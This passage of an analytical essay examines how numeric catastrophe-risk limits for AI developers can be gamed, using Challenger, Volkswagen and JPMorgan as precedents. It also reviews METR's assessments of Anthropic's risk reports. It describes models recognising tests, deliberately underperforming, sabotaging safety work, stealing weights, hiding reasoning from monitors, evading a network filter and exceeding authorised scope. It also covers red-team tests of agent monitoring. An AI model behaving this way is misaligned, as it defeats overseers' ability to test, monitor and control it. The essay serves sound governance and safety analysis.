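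NASA narrowed a definition in this way before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that American aviation regulators treated a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in many of the Shuttle's blades but came to count only a complete fracture as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that regular inspections might make this safe, but he doubted that anyone knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough for a blade to last through a flight.

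A limit can prevent such changes by fixing the severity in deaths and dollars before anyone makes an estimate, and by counting every disaster to which the model contributed substantially. Developers would then be responsible for some disasters they could hardly have prevented. Analysts would also have to trace long chains of causes, a task that Kasirzadeh considers enormously complex. And any fixed death toll leaves out other harms, such as a gradual breakdown of trust in democratic institutions.

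The choice of baseline determines how much risk the developer can subtract. In the example, the developer subtracted half but may have had little evidence for that figure. If the "existing tools" included last year's AI models, it also subtracted risk that the AI industry itself had created. A limit can prevent this by fixing the baseline at a date before modern AI and requiring developers to report the total risk as well as the added risk. But as more time passes after that date, it gets harder to estimate how well an attacker would have done without AI.

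Counting risk per model helps companies that have many models. Kasirzadeh points out that a family of models can exceed a threshold together even if each one is below it. Testing each model separately can also miss some of the risk. Suppose that 0.6 of the 1.5 percentage points of added risk arise only when an attacker combines two models. If each of the three developers tests only its own model, each finds a risk of 0.3 percent, and their reports add up to 0.9 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

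The remedy is a single limit on the total risk from everything a company trains, uses internally or offers to customers, including uses in combination with other companies' models. A company close to the limit might then have to withdraw an older model that customers relied on before releasing a new one. Whoever checked the total would need to know about unreleased models, which companies guard closely, and the combined uses would be hard to study without rival companies' cooperation.

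### Choosing how to estimate it

After analysts decide what to count, they list the ways a disaster could happen. A developer that wants a lower total can dismiss some of these scenarios as speculative. This is easy because, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools they connect. Omissions that may each look harmless can together exceed the whole limit. For example, 40 omitted scenarios with an annual risk of 0.03 percent each add up to about 1.2 percent.

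A stricter procedure would require the developer to list every scenario it excludes, with a reason and a provisional probability, and let outsiders add others. It could also set aside part of the limit for dangers that nobody has thought of. But the provisional probabilities would mostly be guesses, and opponents of a harmless model could block it by proposing enough scenarios. Part of the list would also have to stay secret, because a detailed list of ways to cause a disaster could help an attacker.

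The analysts then need experts to supply the numbers that tests can't. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
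| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The highest estimate is at least a thousand times the lowest, although everyone in the table was familiar with the engines. An AI developer that knows its experts' views in advance could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing which of them to ask, without asking anyone to lie. Of the 98 statements in Schuett and colleagues' survey, respondents agreed second most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54 on the scale from −2 to 2).

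To prevent this, an independent body could draw the experts at random from a pool defined in advance and publish every answer. But people who are both independent and well informed are hard to find. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that AI companies already employed a majority of the people working on AI safety. A panel that excluded those employees would lose much of the available knowledge about how the models behave.

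The developer also has to combine the experts' answers. Suppose seven of ten experts put the annual risk at 0.3 percent and the other three put it at 5 percent. The median is 0.3 percent, but the mean is 1.7 percent. If the experts are equally credible, the mean is the better estimate, as it was for a single analyst's uncertainty, so a limit could specify it. But then one expert in ten who answered 12 percent would put the developer over the limit, whatever the others answered. A rule that dropped extreme answers would prevent this, but it might exclude the only expert who had noticed a real danger.

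### Treating missing evidence as good news

Some steps in a risk model will have no recorded failures, either because the safeguards work or because nobody has tested them much. In the earlier risk model for weapons, people made 20 serious attempts a year. Of the attempts that got past the safeguards, 10 percent gained decisive help, and 5 percent of those succeeded. Suppose a developer runs 100 test attacks and its safeguards stop them all. If it concludes that no real attack will get through, its estimate of the risk is zero. By the rule of three, up to about 3 percent might get through, which gives

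$$20 \times 0.03 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.003$$

or 0.3 percent per year. If the developer had run no tests and assumed that every attack would get through, the figure would be about 10 percent.

NASA officials went further and treated a warning as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when someone cut it three times that deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode. The damage meant something was wrong, and since nobody understood the cause, it could be much worse on the next flight. On Challenger's last flight, a seal failed. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it argued that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was evidence of safety because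 nobody was hurt.

NASA also set aside relevant data. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might reduce the rate to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman noted that it was unclear whether they meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

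A regulator could require an unfavourable default value for each step until the developer provides evidence for a lower one. Kasirzadeh makes a similar proposal for the most capable models. Developers would have to demonstrate safety before going further, and would classify a model at a higher safety level even if its estimated risk was below the usual threshold for that level. This would delay some useful models. Overestimates from cautious values also compound. If a risk model multiplies four values and each is three times too high, the result is 81 times too high.

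The default could depend on how hard the testers looked. Greenblatt said that when people try hard to make a model do something harmful and find nothing very suspicious, this is "non-trivial evidence, though not amazing". Someone would still have to judge whether the testers had tried hard, which is difficult when the developer employs them.

### Tuning the model to the test

A developer that knows what a test measures can train the model on similar questions or release whichever version scores best. This is an example of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Schuett and colleagues' respondents gave the problem an average rating of 1.20.

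In a dialogue with Habryka, Greenblatt thought evaluations could detect when the chance of an existential disaster rose above 1 percent, though 0.1 percent might be harder. Habryka replied that this might work for a "randomly sampled" system but not for an "adversarially selected" one. Under a safety framework, companies with billions of dollars at stake try to get past the test, so the systems that pass are no longer typical.

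Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test passes all 80 safe models and 5 percent of the dangerous ones. Of the 81 models that pass, one is dangerous, or about 1.2 percent. Now suppose developers adjust the 19 models that failed until they pass. If half of the adjustments remove the danger and the other half only hide it from the test, all 100 models pass and on average 10.5 of them are dangerous. A model that passes the same test is now more than eight times as likely to be dangerous.

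Greenblatt agreed that tests that would allow a company to proceed are very tricky to design. He was more optimistic about tests that show when a model has become dangerous, even if the model deliberately underperforms. But he didn't claim that these tests would withstand heavy pressure to make a capable model look weak. Reviewing the dialogue later, he wrote that companies probably wouldn't commit in advance to specific tests that are hard to cheat, and he put more hope in outsiders reviewing all the evidence.

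Habryka's objection is strongest for abilities that customers wouldn't miss. A company that sells its model as an expert programmer can't easily make it fail programming tests, since customers would notice. Far fewer would notice if it underperformed on questions about dangerous pathogens.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests, turned the pollution controls fully on during them, and made the controls less effective in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported that about 482,000 diesel cars sold since 2008 had the software. American law relied partly on manufacturers, who had to certify that their products would meet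 the standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

Regulators found the software after a 2014 analysis of the cars' emissions in use raised questions. Researchers at West Virginia University did the analysis with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation (DieselNet, *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). A week after the EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015, the agency told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for such devices (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015).

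An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would resemble these cars. But someone at Volkswagen had to write the software, while a model could learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, so investigators might find no incriminating code or guilty engineer. Checking behaviour outside the test is also harder with AI. Researchers could take a Volkswagen on the road and measure the same gas that the law limited. With AI they can measure some relevant quantities, such as how often a model in public use gives dangerous answers, but not the annual probability of a catastrophe.

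AI regulators could still use unannounced tests, change them often, make them resemble normal use and require developers to report the results for every version they tried. Other scientists can't check secret tests, though, and a developer that doesn't know why its model failed may struggle to fix it. Each test also becomes less useful once the developer has seen it.

### Vague limits and precise limits

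Suppose a developer's estimate of its annual risk rises from 0.8 percent to 1.4 percent. If it has promised to keep the risk "acceptable", it can decide that 1.4 percent is acceptable because the new model is so useful, and nobody can show that it has changed its standard. If it has promised to stay below 1 percent, it has to reduce the risk, admit that it is over the limit, change the limit openly or find grounds for a lower estimate. A precise limit moves the dispute from the meaning of a word to the assumptions behind a number. Fewer people can follow a dispute about assumptions, which gives the developer some protection from scrutiny, but critics can identify and test each assumption.

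In 2012 JPMorgan Chase had a precise limit on the value at risk of its Chief Investment Office, in this case a daily loss that the office should exceed on only one trading day in 20. The office was making very large bets on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. In January it went over the limit. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model that cut the office's calculated value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate subcommittee that later investigated. The new model didn't make the trades safer, and they went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. In May the bank returned to the old model and raised its published average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

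According to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, the bank's own reports had shown its regulator hundreds of breaches of the bank's risk rules, but the regulator's officials were concentrating on parts of the bank that they considered riskier. At a 2013 Senate hearing, one of them agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a "red flag".

The precise limit didn't stop the trades, but it left a record of when the bank exceeded it, when the model changed and the risk figure each model produced, which helped investigators work out what had happened. If the bank had only promised to keep its trading risk acceptable, investigators would have had much less to compare. Employees can also use a precise limit. Greenblatt wanted companies to have written policies partly because they make it easier for staff to object internally or blow the whistle.

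To prevent a similar change of method, a regulator could require a developer to run the old and new methods side by side for a year, and treat the limit as exceeded if either estimate was above it. This could delay a safe model because of an outdated method. AI also changes so fast that tests designed for one generation of models may reveal little about the next.

JPMorgan's case is the closest of the three precedents to a numeric limit on AI risk, because the bank got back under a limit by changing the calculation. But a bank can check its model against experience. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed the value at risk on about 12 or 13 days, so 30 such days would be strong evidence that the model was wrong. The market also exposed JPMorgan's error within months. By contrast, an AI developer that reported a 0.5 percent annual risk when the true figure was 3 percent would still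 have about a 74 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe.

### Deceit and motivated reasoning

A developer is deceitful if it reports a figure it believes to be false. In motivated reasoning, people believe the figure partly because they want it to be true. For instance, they may check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one.

This habit can greatly raise a developer's chance of passing, even if no one involved lies. In the earlier example of unreliable estimates, a developer with a true risk of 3 percent had about a 32 percent chance of an estimate below the 1 percent limit. Suppose that the developer assumes a mistake and has the analysis redone whenever an estimate is above the limit, but accepts the first estimate that passes. If the errors in each analysis are independent, its chance of passing rises to about 54 percent with two attempts and 69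 percent with three.

It can be hard to identify why a risk figure is too low, as JPMorgan's new model shows. The bank's internal review found that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably made the measured risk too low. This may have been an ordinary mistake, but the office had been under pressure to reduce the figure, and people pleased with a result have little reason to look for errors in it. According to Mother Jones, the Senate investigators also found that managers had pressed traders to understate losses by some $660 million over several months, which is much harder to explain as a mistake.

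Working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman suggested that managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. He couldn't determine which explanation was right, even though he had access to documents and could interview the people involved.

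The Shuttle's flight record supports the higher estimate of risk. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions. The probability of at least two losses would have been about 39 percent if the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 per mission, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

AI developers face some of the same pressures as NASA, because a high risk estimate can delay a launch and endanger funding. But they are unlikely to learn from experience as clearly as NASA did whether their estimates were right. NASA's leaders were the optimists, whereas Anthropic's chief executive has publicly warned that AI could go very badly. His warning covers more than his own company's models, so it could be consistent with a low official estimate for them. But an outsider could reasonably ask the company to reconcile the two.

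An outsider with only the published assessment can look for a pattern in its choices. Suppose an assessment involves eight independent choices, and an unbiased team would be equally likely to raise or lower the risk estimate with each one. The chance that all eight would lower it is 1 in 256. That pattern would be good evidence of bias, but it wouldn't show whether the bias was deliberate. Whether it was deliberate matters less for prevention than for punishment, because rules that fix the method in advance and require developers to report every result work against both deliberate and unintentional bias.

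Evidence of deceit usually has to come from inside the company. Volkswagen's software was unusually clear evidence because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a car to run its pollution controls at full strength only during tests. The nearest equivalent for a risk estimate would be a private figure much higher than the published one. A developer can avoid creating that evidence by never writing down a private figure, unless a rule requires its staff to record their own estimates before they learn the official one.

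## What outside reviewers can verify

With the developer's permission, an outside reviewer can see the test logs, messages and private estimates behind a risk assessment, which people who read only the published version can't. If a developer reports a 0.5 percent annual risk of causing a catastrophe and invites a reviewer to check, the reviewer might try to confirm any of four things, each of which requires different access.

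| What the reviewer tries to confirm | Access needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed the procedure | The rules and dated records of who did what | The procedure may be a poor one |
| The evidence is real | Raw test results, the model itself and private interviews with staff | The evidence may not support the estimate |
| The reasoning from the evidence to the estimate is sound | The whole risk model, and its authors' answers to questions | Everyone may have missed the same danger |
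| The true probability is below the limit | No access would be enough | The estimate may be wrong even if everything above is right |

Anthropic has committed to commission a check of its procedures about once a year. The check will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass one even if its risk estimate were badly wrong.

To confirm that evidence is real, a reviewer has to see material that the developer didn't select. A set of 300 harmless conversations picked by the developer shows only that those 300 exist. But if the reviewer draws 300 at random from the logs and can recognise a problem when it occurs, finding none suggests that the problem affects less than about 1 percent of conversations, by the rule of three.

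The company has no record of the true probability of a catastrophe, which depends partly on things it can't observe, such as how many people are planning attacks. Waiting doesn't help much, because one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the probability is low.

A clean review can still support the claim by making a hidden flaw less likely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the developer's argument contains a serious flaw. The risk is 0.5 percent if the argument is sound and 5 percent if it is flawed, so the overall risk is 1.4 percent. A reviewer who would find three out of four such flaws looks for one and finds nothing. The chance of a flaw falls to

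$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8} \approx 5.9\%$$

and the overall risk to about 0.8 percent, which is under a one percent limit. If the reviewer would find only one flaw in four, the overall risk is still about 1.2 percent. A regulator could estimate how good reviewers are by planting errors in a practice report and counting how many they find.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

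*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) assessed whether the company's models might take harmful actions of their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report is about 60 pages long and covers nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety research, stealing its own weights or sabotaging decisions in a government. The work took about six months and required information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Anthropic (2025) had already determined that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold for which it expected to need such a report, so no decision depended on the report's conclusion.

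Anthropic chose two reviewers, an internal team and METR. Both disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion. Bowman says METR had no financial relationship with the company. METR received the full report, the internal team's critique and sample data from earlier tests. The public version left out details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations. METR judged these redactions reasonable in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

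METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about what Opus 4 might do without writing down its reasoning. Training could have taught the model to recognise tests or hide bad behaviour by something like instinct, and METR thought Anthropic was too confident that its evaluations would reveal this. METR still thought training was unlikely to have had this effect and that Opus 4 was too limited to pose much danger. It called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later in the same document. Anthropic has since used those two labels for different levels of risk.

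The review's most useful result came from a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model during training for writing down thoughts about deception, since such penalties could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

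METR could check much less of the underlying evidence. To test the checklist answers, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model. The review therefore supports Anthropic's reasoning more strongly than its factual claims.

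METR also recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models will perform. Reviewers could score these within months, which would give them some basis for trusting or doubting the company's judgment about dangers they can't test.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR (2026) later reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to five passages omitted from the public version. Its next review, of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, was much more critical. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research was very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

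The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 0.1 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49 percent. Five people initially gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

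METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected to the coarse answers, the small sample and the decision to question only people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on those five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent.

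METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. This is an honest way to review a risk estimate, but it can't help a company decide whether to release a model, because some of the decisive evidence appeared only after the release.

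Anthropic could have vetoed this review entirely, which METR says was because the process is still a pilot. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never appeared.

### The terms in Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up as a check on its commercial incentives, can also request a review, though that review may be private.

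Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold. The first condition concerns a particular model, so Anthropic's November 2026 statement that the company had met the research threshold may not have made a review mandatory. Anthropic has sought reviews more often than the policy seems to require. METR published reviews of two sections of the August 2026 risk report, on October 20 and November 5.

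Anthropic selects the reviewers, after consulting its board and with the trust's approval. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the people involved can't have family members or partners there. The policy also warns against teams whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. It doesn't specify who pays the reviewers, so a reviewer could apparently accept a fee from Anthropic if it had enough other income.

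Reviewers receive everything except material that Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, but Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers. A biologist who sees only the weapons chapter can't say whether the company's total risk is under one percent. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture or cost, but may otherwise criticise the report and the company's conduct.

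External reviewers receive a risk report only after Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer have approved it and decided what to do about the model. The reviewers get it within a week after it goes to the board and the trust. Anthropic says it will try to complete external reviews before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later. Reviewers are supposed to comment on the overall level of risk, but nobody has to give a probability.

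### Evaluators inside the company

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

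NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, as it could in the spring, and this is a clear improvement. It can still require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

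Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in an intermediate tier can publish without approval but have less access than METR. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

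Anthropic chose METR for this role. It says that evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company they examine, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). But neither Infobae nor NDTV reports who pays for the six researchers' work. METR does have other money, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

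The ban on architecture details could matter for safety. One assumption in METR's 2025 checklist was that the model doesn't do large amounts of hidden computation between the words it produces, which would let it reason where nobody can read it. If METR can't examine the architecture, it may have to take Anthropic's word for this.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get whole teams and decades of established process, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Security companies benefit from demand for audits, but he is probably right that six people will have to leave much of the material unread. In the JPMorgan case, the bank's regulator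 had reports of hundreds of breaches but was focused on other matters.

A small team can still learn a lot by attacking one safeguard. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents early in 2026, and a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI that autumn. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Such tests show directly that monitoring can fail, but not how often it would fail against a model trying to evade it.

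### Judgment, second estimates and the burden of proof

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a different role for reviewers when looking back on his 2023 dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*. A company would commit in advance to a procedure instead of a test. A third party would examine the safety report and all relevant internal knowledge, then publicly state the level of risk and whether the public should know anything the company had withheld. Greenblatt says the idea is mostly not his own.

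A company can train its model to pass a fixed test, but training it to satisfy a third party who may ask about anything is much harder. The third party can also use evidence that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its policy. But the third party's standards may drift, and outsiders can't reproduce its judgment as they can a test score. If the company picks the third party, it can look for a lenient one.

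METR came close to doing this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which gives METR's own assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Another option is to have two teams estimate the risk separately, which would show how much the estimate depends on who produces it. The two teams that reviewed the pilot report didn't make separate estimates. They both started from the same document and could have repeated its mistakes.

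Combining the estimates also reduces error, but only if the teams make different mistakes. Suppose, as before, that each team's estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth about two-thirds of the time. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of the two estimates is within a factor of about 5 of the truth just as often. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, perhaps because both teams read the same research and consult the same experts, the factor is still about 9.

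A regulator could instead require both estimates to be below one percent. If their errors are independent, a developer whose true risk is 3 percent would pass about 10 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under a single estimate. But a developer whose true risk is 0.3 percent, which is under the limit, would fail about half the time instead of 30 percent.

If the developer has the burden of proof, as Campos wants, the reviewer only needs to find a serious gap in the developer's argument and doesn't have to estimate the risk. Greenblatt's proposal relies on the reviewer's own judgment of the risk, which can lead to a different result. METR thought the risk was very low but that the evidence in the February 2026 report was inadequate, so Anthropic would have passed under Greenblatt's proposal and failed under Campos's.

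Holding back Opus 4.6 for that reason would have delayed a model that METR considered safe in this respect. It would also have pushed Anthropic to run a better survey before release instead of relying on what happened afterwards. Such delays become easier to justify as models become more capable, because gathering evidence through months of public use becomes more dangerous.

### When credible estimates run from 0.1 to 5 percent

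Suppose two teams use the earlier risk model for AI-assisted weapons and agree on the chances that a serious attempt gets past the safeguards, receives decisive help from the AI and succeeds. Together, these give each attempt a 0.025 percent chance of causing a disaster. If one team expects 4 attempts a year and the other expects 200, their estimates of the annual risk are 0.1 percent and about 5 percent.

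The most useful finding is that the developer meets a one percent limit if there are fewer than about 40 serious attempts a year. A reviewer who reported this as well as the range would let readers see exactly what the two teams disagree about.

Whether the developer passes depends on how much weight the reviewer gives each estimate and on which figure the limit applies to.

| What the reviewer believes | Median | Mean | 95% upper bound |
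|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.1% estimate is right with 90% probability, otherwise the 5% estimate | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Five estimates are equally credible: 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8% and 5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 5% |
| The risk follows a lognormal distribution, with 5% of the probability below 0.1% and 5% above 5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 5% |
| The 0.1% and 5% estimates are equally credible | 2.6% (midpoint) | 2.6% | 5% |

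The developer fails on the upper bound in every row. It passes on the median unless the two extreme estimates are equally credible, and it passes on the mean only if the reviewer strongly favours the low estimate. With only those two estimates, the mean reaches one percent when the high estimate gets about 18 percent of the weight. A reviewer should publish this 18 percent threshold, because readers may find it easier to judge whether the high estimate deserves more weight than to produce their own estimate.

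The mean is the better figure here for the same reason it is with a single analyst's uncertainty. If the limit applied to the upper bound, this developer could pass only by finding evidence that rules out most of the higher values.

Whoever sets the limit has to specify which figure will be compared with it before anyone sees the estimates, because a reviewer who chose the figure afterwards would often be deciding whether the developer passes. Even averaging the two teams' estimates of 0.1 and 5 percent requires a choice of method. The ordinary average is about 2.6 percent, which fails, and the geometric mean is about 0.7 percent, which passes. If the limit doesn't specify a figure, the reviewer should publish the median, the mean and the upper bound, and decline to certify that the developer complies.

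To settle their disagreement, the two teams need better information about how many people are trying to build such weapons. An intelligence agency is more likely to have that information than METR or the developer.

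## What would make a threshold binding

Suppose the reviewers settle their disagreement and conclude that a developer's annual risk is 2 percent, twice the limit. If the developer can raise the limit to 3 percent the next morning, their finding changes nothing. A limit is binding only if exceeding it has a consequence that the developer can't remove on its own. That depends on who holds four powers:

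- setting the limit
- declaring that the developer has exceeded it
- deciding what happens then
- changing the rule

A company can give away one of these powers and keep the rest. If outsiders can declare a breach but the company decides the consequence, they can embarrass the company but can't stop it. Outsiders also need enough access to find the breach. One of OpenAI's new outside assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

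### When Anthropic may go ahead

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It then dropped that pledge. Its current policy commits it to delaying a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this obligation holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good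 as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind or already ahead, which is probably when the total risk is highest. They also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, which it expects in many cases. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic says it made the change because the public faces the combined risk from all developers, so a pause by one could make the world less safe. Suppose two developers each have half the customers. The careful one's models carry an annual risk of 1.5 percent and its rival's carry 3 percent, for a total of about 4.5 percent. If the careful developer pauses to get below a one percent limit, its customers may switch to the rival. If that doubles the rival's risk, the total rises to about 6 percent.

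This argument works best for misuse, where the risk grows with the number of customers. It is weaker for dangers that come from building more advanced models, because a pause by one leading developer might slow its rivals too. Any company can also believe that it is the careful one. If every developer adopted Anthropic's second commitment, none would have to prove that its models were safe until the others did.

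Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar escape clause, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

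Anthropic must meet extra requirements to use the escape clause. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, whereas in other cases the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision. Anthropic must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment and what it did to encourage regulation, so outsiders would learn that it had relied on the comparison.

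A limit that a company can change without advance notice can't restrain it for long. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. It revised the policy four times between February 24 and July 8, 2026. These frequent revisions haven't let Anthropic avoid every awkward announcement, since it said in November that it had met the research threshold, which one of the July changes concerned.

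According to Scott Wiener's office, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, which third parties would verify. Each company could then slow down without waiting for its rivals, with some assurance that they were doing the same. The agreement would still be voluntary unless the companies made it an enforceable contract.

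### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused or delayed training several times in 2026 without a numeric limit on risk. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20, an agent in another training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

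OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A company can therefore stop work at considerable expense without estimating a probability. These decisions responded to events people could observe, such as an agent reaching a system it shouldn't have. If OpenAI had relied on a one percent limit instead, its staff would first have had to agree on how much the incident raised the annual risk of a catastrophe, which might have taken longer than the pause itself.

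But OpenAI chose when to stop and would choose when to resume. It acted when the public was paying close attention, and a less visible warning, such as a gradual rise in a risk estimate, might not have led to a pause. The company seems to accept that voluntary restraint isn't enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading developers and for government measures that change their incentives.

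In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, that suspension was binding, because Anthropic couldn't end it alone. But other developers had no public threshold showing what would lead to the same treatment.

### Numbers for severity, words for likelihood

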